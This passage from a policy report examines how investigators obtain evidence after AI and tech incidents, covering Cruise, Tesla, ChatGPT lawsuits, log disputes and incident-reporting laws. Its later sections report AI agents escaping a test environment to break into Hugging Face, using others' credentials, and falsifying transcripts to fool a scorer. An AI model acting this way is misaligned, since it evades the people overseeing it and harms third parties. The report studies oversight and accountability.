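OpenAI decided what Wijk and colleagues could see, and it could have ended their access after two days. Regulators and courts can order a company to hand over its records. But they have to know what to ask for, and they often learn from the company which records exist.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that developed the software and ran the service. According to prosecutors, the taxi ran over her and stopped, failed to detect her underneath, then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024).

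Cruise had the car's video, but its required crash report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash. Staff had planned to play the video without describing it, but a poor internet connection disrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging.

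Anyone who read only the written report would have learned that another driver started the collision, and would have had little reason to demand the rest of the recording. The regulator had no access to the missing fact, even though it was never in danger of being lost.

Findings about Cruise's intentions differ. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that employees had meant to deceive anyone. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Companies sometimes accept a charge to end a case, but the admission is still stronger evidence than Quinn Emanuel's review, which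 Cruise paid for.

Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Other consequences cost Cruise far more. Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA* that California revoked the company's licence, and that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

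### Crash data that Tesla said it did not have

An injured person in the United States can obtain evidence by suing. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant records. The claimant can then use a process called discovery to request documents, send the company written questions and question a representative under oath. If the company refuses, a judge can order it to comply and penalise it if it doesn't. The claimant can also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, such as a developer whose customer is the defendant.

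Discovery covers only relevant records, and the request must be proportionate to what is at stake. It also depends on the company searching properly and describing the results honestly, as a lawsuit against Tesla showed.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

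Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, but Tesla said it did not have the data. In August 2025, The Washington Post reported that an expert working for the plaintiffs had recovered it from a chip in the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla called this an honest mistake.

The record that had seemed impossible to get had therefore existed in two places. The plaintiffs could prove this only because they had access to the car's hardware. The pharmacy customer's daughter has no such chip to examine. If the vendor told her it had no log, she would have to find another record that contradicted the claim or persuade a judge to order a search.

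In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict is not a finding that Tesla hid evidence. But trust in the company came up several times at the trial, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, so the recovered data may have mattered for more than its technical content.

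Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only the $42.6 million in compensatory damages that Tesla owes, the limit would be about $128 million.

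The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects to the duty to add safety features and to the size of the punitive award. Tesla could win on either point without changing what is known about the missing data.

### Conversations that families have, and ones they lack

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. Unlike the doctors in the bromide case, they could quote the chatbot's words from the start.

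OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It argues that he misused ChatGPT, broke its terms of service and ignored the chatbot's repeated suggestions to seek help, as Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI also submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal and said the complaint had quoted them selectively. Even with the same transcripts, the two sides can disagree about which passages matter and whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

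The phone could not show what happened inside OpenAI. The family's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. His parents would need OpenAI's internal records and staff testimony to find out whether anyone saw the flags and why the conversations continued. The suit was still under way in March 2026, and its allegations are not findings.

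The estate of Suzanne Adams started with much less evidence. In August 2025, Adams's son killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted videos of some of his conversations with ChatGPT, which the estate says reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. The public excerpts included no discussion of killing her. The estate says in its suit that OpenAI declined to provide the full chat history. Fortune (2025) describes the suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

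The missing conversations might support the estate's case or weaken it. They were in the son's account, so his mother's estate could not simply download them, and OpenAI could reasonably hesitate to give a dead user's private conversations to someone else. In a lawsuit, the estate can ask a judge to weigh those concerns against its need for the evidence. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over the two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

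In February 2026, the San Francisco court began handling a group of similar suits together. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed new complaints against OpenAI in a single week in October. One of the private suits, filed by Tech Justice Law, concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Many complaints can show that an allegation is common, but they don't establish that any one complaint is true.

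### Twenty million strangers' conversations

The most extensive dispute over chatbot records arose in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. The court had to consider when a company must stop deleting conversations and who may read them. An investigator who wanted to know how often a chatbot gave wrong medication doses would face both questions.

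On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who were not involved in the case. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

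The two sides agreed in October 2025 to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). By then they were arguing about which stored conversations OpenAI had to produce. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that might be relevant.

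OpenAI's proposal had a reasonable basis. In a November brief, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million sampled conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim that ChatGPT repeated articles word for word. In December, OpenAI (2025) called producing the whole sample one of the largest transfers of private information that a US district court had ever ordered.

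But a search for copied phrases could miss answers that paraphrased an article, and the publishers also needed the conversations without matches to judge how common copying was. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as saying that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

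OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang said this was more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

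In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit and kept deleting some after Wang's order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that it compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable. If this is true, the compressed conversations still exist but are hard to access, and the deleted ones may be permanently lost.

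In the motion, the publishers also accuse OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it could not search its logs, when it had already searched some of them for the publishers' articles. They say a witness revealed this in April 2026, after the main period for gathering evidence had ended. Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

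Judge Wang's orders are rulings, while her comments about the redactions were remarks at a hearing. The claim that OpenAI deliberately concealed evidence is still one side's allegation. In February, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with the preservation order.

The deletions matter because OpenAI is using the sample to defend itself. In September 2026, it asked Stein to rule in its favour without a trial, and PPC Land reports that OpenAI counted only 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about 1.2 per million. That rate applies to all conversations if the sample is representative, but the law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes deleted chats, temporary chats and those of business customers on the Enterprise plan. The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations originally selected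 because they had since been deleted.

Suppose users tend to delete chats that contain reproduced articles, so that a million missing conversations contained them 50 times as often as the rest. Those conversations would have had about 60 reproductions instead of the one or so in their replacements, raising the count from 24 to about 83. Nobody knows whether deleted chats differ this much, and even 83 in 20 million is a low rate. The calculation shows only that losing 5% of a sample can more than triple the result when the losses aren't random.

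The effect could be greater in an injury case. People may be especially likely to delete conversations about illness or suicide, so a sample of surviving chats could understate how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers on those subjects.

Stein gave the publishers until 25 November 2026 to seek a ruling on their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, with the last replies due on 18 December, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that Stein would probably decide within months whether the case should go to trial in 2027.

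### Good reasons to keep records confidential

People can object to releasing chat logs without wanting to protect OpenAI, because the users are not parties to the lawsuit, most will never learn that a stranger has read their words, and nobody can reverse a leak. Removing users' names may not protect them. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that someone could link much of an "anonymised" dataset to real people with a little work.

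Courts usually respond to a privacy objection by ordering a sample with identifying details removed, under a protective order that limits who may read it and how they may use it. OpenAI's 19 billion redactions show the risk of removing too much. The objection's strength also depends on whose conversations the investigator wants. The pharmacy customer can consent to the release of his own, but the Greenwich estate wanted someone else's, and a regulator counting wrong doses would need those of thousands of strangers.

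Companies also resist disclosure to protect trade secrets. A developer may have spent billions of dollars on a model, and a court can't undo the disclosure once a competitor learns how it was trained. The developer may reasonably fear that the other side's expert will later work for a rival. A protective order can therefore restrict the material to lawyers and approved outside experts, who may have to inspect it in a room that the company controls.

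The publishers had to inspect OpenAI's training data this way, on laptops in a "sandbox" in San Francisco. They say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. This arrangement can protect a secret, but it lets the company control the conditions of the search. It is also expensive, and the pharmacy customer's daughter could hardly afford to send experts across the country for weeks.

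Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. After a serious incident, engineers need to be able to tell the lawyers what went wrong. Without privilege, they would have even more reason not to write anything down, and the company might give worse answers to everyone, including its regulators. But privilege does not cover the facts themselves, so a vendor can't make an activity log secret by emailing it to a lawyer.

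It can be hard to decide what legal privilege protects. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to share its in-house lawyers' messages about why it had deleted datasets of pirated books. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026), Stein said two months later that privilege might protect the messages, though it was "not a good look" that OpenAI had wavered. Normally, a company lists the documents it is withholding, so the other side at least knows they exist, and a judge can read disputed ones in private.

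Some records are dangerous to release, such as the attack commands and credentials from the Hugging Face break-in. That is a good reason not to publish them before somebody has fixed the weaknesses involved, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a qualified investigator, because a court can seal the file, have passwords removed and require experts to work on secure machines.

### When the evidence no longer exists

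None of these remedies helps if the record has been destroyed. US federal courts have a separate rule for lost electronic records. It applies only if the company should have kept the record, the company failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to make up for it. The judge can tell jurors to assume the record was unfavourable to the company, but only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

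The publishers want Stein to find that the missing logs would have shown substantial copying. A vendor that deleted the pharmacy conversation on schedule, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, would probably face no penalty.

In most of the European Union, claimants have had fewer ways to obtain an opponent's records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives them a right to evidence and can shift part of the burden of proof. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. However, if an update substantially modifies an AI system, the modified system counts as placed on the market on the date of the change.

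The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Liability is strict, but the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

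In the pharmacy case, the customer would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. Article 9 would then let him ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have to consider confidential information and trade secrets. It could also require the vendor to present the evidence in a form the customer could understand. The vendor could also ask for the customer's evidence, such as his screenshot.

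If the vendor does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective. The court must presume the same if the customer shows that the chatbot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect, and poisoning is a typical result of taking a weekly dose every day.

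A customer who has received the available evidence may still find it excessively difficult to prove his case, particularly if the product is technically complex. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided he shows that whatever he wants presumed is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

No court has yet applied these rules to a chatbot. On the directive's wording, the outcome of the pharmacy case would probably depend on what had happened to the log:

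| What happened to the log | Disclosure under Article 9 | Likely effect of Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor has it and defies an order | The court can require it | The court presumes a defect |
| The vendor deleted it on schedule before anyone complained | Nothing to disclose | No presumption from the deletion alone; the customer needs other evidence that a defect is likely |
| The vendor deleted it after the complaint | Nothing to disclose | Unclear; a court might treat this as a refusal or apply national rules on destroyed evidence |
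| The chatbot lacked a logging function that the law required | Nothing to disclose | A recital supports presuming a defect |
| Only the developer has it | The court can require it if the customer also sues the developer | The developer's refusal would count against the developer, but perhaps not the vendor |

A company that refuses to disclose an unfavourable log may therefore be worse off than one that deleted the same log a month earlier. This gives companies a reason to keep logs only as long as the law requires. They also have a reason to keep them longer, because a vendor without a log loses one of its best means of rebutting a presumption.

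The vendor might also argue that the fault lay in the database entry. According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The comparison may fail because a chatbot, unlike the newspaper, is software. But the vendor would have a better argument if the assistant had accurately repeated a wrong entry than if it had misread a correct one.

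If the log is gone, the customer's chances depend on what other evidence survives. If a screenshot and a database backup show different doses, that would be strong evidence that a defect was likely, and he could then argue that the missing log made full proof excessively difficult. With only his memory of the conversation, he might not persuade a court that a defect was likely, or even that his claim was plausible enough to obtain the vendor's other records.

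## What do the rules require, and what would narrow the gap?

The pharmacy customer would have a better case if a law had required the vendor to keep his conversation. The EU's AI Act contains a similar requirement, but that requirement does not apply yet. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, but those laws don't require anyone to keep logs.

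### What companies must record, keep and report

| Law | Record | Keep | Report | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events, in automatic logs | Logs for at least six months, technical documentation for ten years | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | National authorities can demand documents and logs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | How the developer trained and tested the model | Current documentation, part of which goes to companies that build on the model | Serious incidents, for the most powerful models only | The European Commission can demand documents and test the model |
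| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, for the largest developers | No specified evidence about incidents | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days | No routine technical inspection |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | No specified evidence about incidents | The same incidents, within 72 hours | No routine technical inspection |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | No specified evidence about incidents | The same incidents | An independent audit every year |

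The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are the most useful to an investigator. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for much longer than the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API data. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. The provider must tell a national authority once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, so it can't wait for proof.

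The provider must then investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authority. If this rule had covered the pharmacy's vendor, its engineers would probably have had to notify the authority before correcting the dosage entry.

But the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably count as high-risk only if it were a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The Act may therefore not require the vendor to log conversations until August 2028, if at all.

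The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They require developers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. This information could help the vendor decide what to test, but it would not explain any particular conversation.

The state laws cover only companies that train models with enormous computing power, so neither the vendor nor the pharmacy has duties under them. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to securities regulation because the Illinois law makes developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and leaves the public to judge the results. California's law took effect in January 2026 and allows fines of up to $1 million, according to Eastgate Software (2026). New York's takes effect in January 2027.

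California must also accept reports from the public. The daughter could submit one, but her father's illness would not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

### Why the July break-in fell below the threshold

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

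The remaining category doesn't require harm, but an incident must meet three conditions. The model must have used deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. And the way it did so must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the break-in arguably met the testing condition, because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. They were unsure about the deception condition, since no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They considered the catastrophic-risk condition the hardest to meet. California officials said the incident did not reach the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research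 organisation GovAI.

In mid-August, the METR and Redwood team found the transcripts that agents had falsified to fool a scorer. This was the best evidence of deception, one of the law's conditions, but it came from an investigation that the law did not require. It also came too late to affect the decision whether to report. OpenAI had learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a 15-day deadline starting then would have passed on 4 August.

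Arnold and Llerena make the same objection in general terms. A regulator wants incident reports to find out whether an event involved deception or signals a greater danger, but these laws make the duty to report depend on the answers. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking, or exposes a security failure. GovAI similarly recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

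A wider definition would bring in more reports, many of them trivial. Anthropic's search for break-ins, for example, flagged millions of transcripts but found only four serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports, and send a short notice of an urgent one while they are still dealing with it. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that has to report whatever its assessments reveal could otherwise avoid reporting by assessing less.

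California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, contrasts this notice with the doubts about the state laws, though its full title adds "If We're Lucky". The notice does not prove that the Act required it. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as serious harm to health or property, and the break-in does not clearly fit. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed goes further and covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Most of the agents also ran on an unreleased model, and the Act's duties mainly concern models already on the market. In July, the European Commission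 could not yet fine a developer for failing to report.

### Reports without investigations

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A lower threshold would not fix this. According to Arnold and Llerena, the report itself needs little more than a date and a brief summary.

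A developer could therefore report an incident on day 15 and delete the logs on its usual schedule on day 30 without breaking these laws. It would have to stop deleting if it expected a lawsuit, but an incident that hurt nobody may not lead to one. OpenAI kept its transcripts and its research model after the July break-in, but the state laws did not require it to, and another company might have kept less.

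Illinois's annual audit only partly fills the gap. An auditor could find that a developer's procedures for preserving evidence are poor, which might lead the developer to improve them before the next incident. But an auditor who arrives ten months after an incident can examine only what the developer chose to keep.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. A court may consider an audit when deciding whether a company is liable, but the audit does not settle the question. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside AI companies and broader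 incident reporting.

### What federal officials expect

On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how US prosecutors will assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. (The guidance uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to do.) Unlike the state laws, the guidance covers companies such as the vendor and the pharmacy.

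The memorandum tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what both people and the AI system did, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). The human side includes instructions, decisions and warnings, so a log of the agents' commands would not be enough in a case like OpenAI's, where staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Prosecutors may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

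The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A vendor that had asked the developer not to store medical conversations could defend that choice more easily if it had kept its own encrypted log than if nobody had kept a record.

The memorandum is guidance for prosecutors. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that it creates no new legal obligations for companies and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. The father's wrong dose would probably never interest a prosecutor, so the vendor might reasonably ignore the guidance. Robinson notes that it is still unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that delete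 records to comply with privacy laws.

Still, the guidance gives companies a reason to look for problems. Smalley quotes a passage saying that detecting misconduct in time to fix and report it can strongly support a finding that a compliance programme works. This partly offsets the fear that a frank internal record will only help a company's opponents in court.

In October, three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) for companies that train and test agents. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Others are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

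The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers development and testing as well as ordinary use, and it does not require harm to an outsider. The July break-in clearly qualifies, and the message board and forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May very probably do too. The definition would have given staff a recognised category for those May events before the agents attacked anybody.

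The definition excludes actions an attacker caused by hiding instructions in text the agent read, so it does not cover an EchoLeak-style theft. It also does not cover the pharmacy's wrong dose, because a chatbot that misreads a database has not compromised anyone's controls.

Some of the advice could have prevented the confusion in the summer's incidents. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, limits on communication between agents, and instructions that clearly state the scope of the task. They also want companies to create channels for outsiders to report incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing such test environments.

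Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies included affected parties only as people companies should coordinate with. If OpenAI had ignored the advice, Hugging Face could not have used it to demand any transcripts.

### Measures that create evidence

A proposed duty to record and keep evidence must already apply when an incident happens if it is to help explain that incident, but proposed rules on access can still help if they are introduced afterwards, as long as the evidence survives.

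GovAI proposes that the law specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The SAFE proposal, which more than 120 organisations support, would require companies to preserve nine kinds of evidence after a reportable event. These include prompts, tool calls, permissions and records of human approval, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*. TinyFish warns that such a list also determines which incidents anyone can see. If a list left out retrieved documents, for example, companies could comply and still be unable to show what the pharmacy's database had returned.

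A duty that begins after a reportable event would often come too late, so the better rule for the father is a minimum retention period that starts with the conversation. Suppose that complaints arrive after an average of 60 days, and that a complaint is equally likely to arrive on any day if it has not arrived already. The share that arrives while a log still exists is then:

1 − e^(−*T*/60), where *T* is the retention period in days

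| Retention period | Complaints that arrive in time | Storage compared with 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 1 times |
| 180 days | 95% | 6 times |
| 365 days | 99.8% | About 12 times |

The 60-day average is invented, and real delays would vary with the type of harm. But the calculation shows why six months may be a sensible compromise. Extending the period from 30 to 180 days would save the log in 56 of every 100 cases, while another six months would save it in only about five more.

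Storing more conversations mostly puts the privacy of people who never complain at risk. A vendor that stores six times as many medical conversations could lose six times as many in a theft. Encryption and strict limits on who may read the log reduce that risk. The vendor could also store the most sensitive conversations for a shorter time, but it would then lose evidence in the cases where it matters most. Storage also costs money, though for text this is likely a minor objection compared with privacy.

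Industry groups are likely to oppose a detailed mandate. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments to NIST from companies and other organisations about the security of AI agents. Many trade associations asked for voluntary, risk-based guidance that does not prescribe particular methods. Other organisations, including the Partnership on AI and the software company Splunk, said that standards for logging agents are underdeveloped. The lack of developed standards is a fair argument against fixing a file format in law, but a weak one against requiring companies to keep the prompt, the retrieved text and the answer, which most logging systems can already record.

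GovAI also recommends reliable attribution. This would have helped Hugging Face, which needed another week to identify the intruders after locking them out. An agent could carry an identifier signed by its developer, so that a company whose systems it entered could find out whom to call. NIST has begun work on standards for agents' identities, permissions and activity logs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

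An identifier works best for an agent that follows the rules. OpenAI's agents used an outside server and other people's credentials, so they could easily have dropped any identifier. The developer's record of outgoing traffic is more useful when an agent escapes. The federal practices recommend routing any necessary network access through a monitored gateway. But a gateway would not have recorded traffic that bypassed it, so the company would also need to close or monitor other routes.

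Attribution also creates a privacy risk. If a personal assistant presents the same identifier to every website, the websites could combine their records and track its user. Identifiers that change regularly, with a key that only the developer holds, would reduce this risk. No rule of this kind could reliably cover downloaded models, because a user who controls the software can remove the identifier.

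Companies could also trace some agents to their developers faster by sharing evidence they already have. If Hugging Face had promptly sent the package server's name to the main developers through a confidential channel, OpenAI might have recognised it sooner. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports in general terms the timely exchange of useful information. A shared channel would cost little, though it could expose a victim's weaknesses if the wrong people had access.

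### Measures that release evidence

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules do not require outside investigations or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with their competitors. The METR and Redwood team's terms did not cover OpenAI's own decisions before the attack, but a mandatory investigation could examine them.

Arnold and Llerena list other questions that a short report would not answer: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what pressures the task created, and how long the company took to notice the breach and tell the people it affected. An investigator could answer some of these from existing records alone. Others may require new tests on the model, so the investigator should be able to order the company to preserve the model and run the tests.

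The main difficulties are money and scarce expertise. Even the METR and Redwood team's short investigation used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A full investigation would take longer, and a state office that handles few AI incidents could not easily keep enough specialists available. Governments could hire outside auditors, but would have to check that the auditors did not depend on the developers under investigation for other work.

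According to LawAI, its official Mackenzie Arnold told an event on the recent break-ins that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". The federal government would probably oppose new state powers. The Department of Justice's January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes President Trump's complaint that state rules create 50 different systems and burden start-ups in particular. Moses writes that the task force is targeting California's laws, among others. A single federal investigator would address the complaint about 50 systems, but not the administration's wider objection to "cumbersome regulation".

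A mandatory investigation still depends on somebody reporting the incident. GovAI therefore proposes pilot schemes that would give companies a safe harbour for candid, early reports. This would protect companies that report their own failures, so it differs from the safe harbour for outside researchers who test a company's product. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

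Such a scheme could reveal information that no log contains, such as a reviewer's decision to dismiss a warning. It might also make staff more willing to write such decisions down, which would create evidence for later investigations. But overly broad protection could harm victims. If the vendor's report of the father's wrong dose made its logs unusable in court, he would be worse off than if the vendor had said nothing.

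A narrower rule would protect the report but leave the underlying facts open to discovery, as legal privilege does. It could also withhold protection in cases of deliberate misconduct and incidents that injured someone. Companies would gain less from this version, so fewer might report, and only a pilot program would show how many fewer.

Investigators also need a secure way to examine what a company has, so that they don't have to rely on selected transcripts, which limited the METR and Redwood team on its first two visits. They could work in a locked room at the company, or use a machine that runs their searches without letting anyone copy the model. The European Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model when it evaluates one.

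Tiered access, like the arrangement between the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, can reduce the risks to trade secrets and users' privacy. But the investigator should control the searches and keep a copy of the results that the company can't erase. Otherwise, she could run into the problems that news publishers say they had with OpenAI's "sandbox".

Secure access takes time to arrange, so a company and its investigators should agree on the arrangements before anything goes wrong. The federal practices recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators as part of preparation. An investigator who arrives within a day can stop a company from deleting the records it still has, although secure access does not create missing records.

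Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what companies tell them about their internal use of AI. They point out that the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. If OpenAI gives the Commission a detailed account, American officials might obtain part of it that way, even though no state law required OpenAI to give it to them.

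### What a board for AI accidents would need

Several proposals are modelled on older safety systems. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, at Stanford University, argue for reporting systems like those in healthcare and transport, because many risks from advanced AI depend on context and may appear only after release. Aviation has two institutions that AI policy could copy, and each obtains a different kind of evidence.

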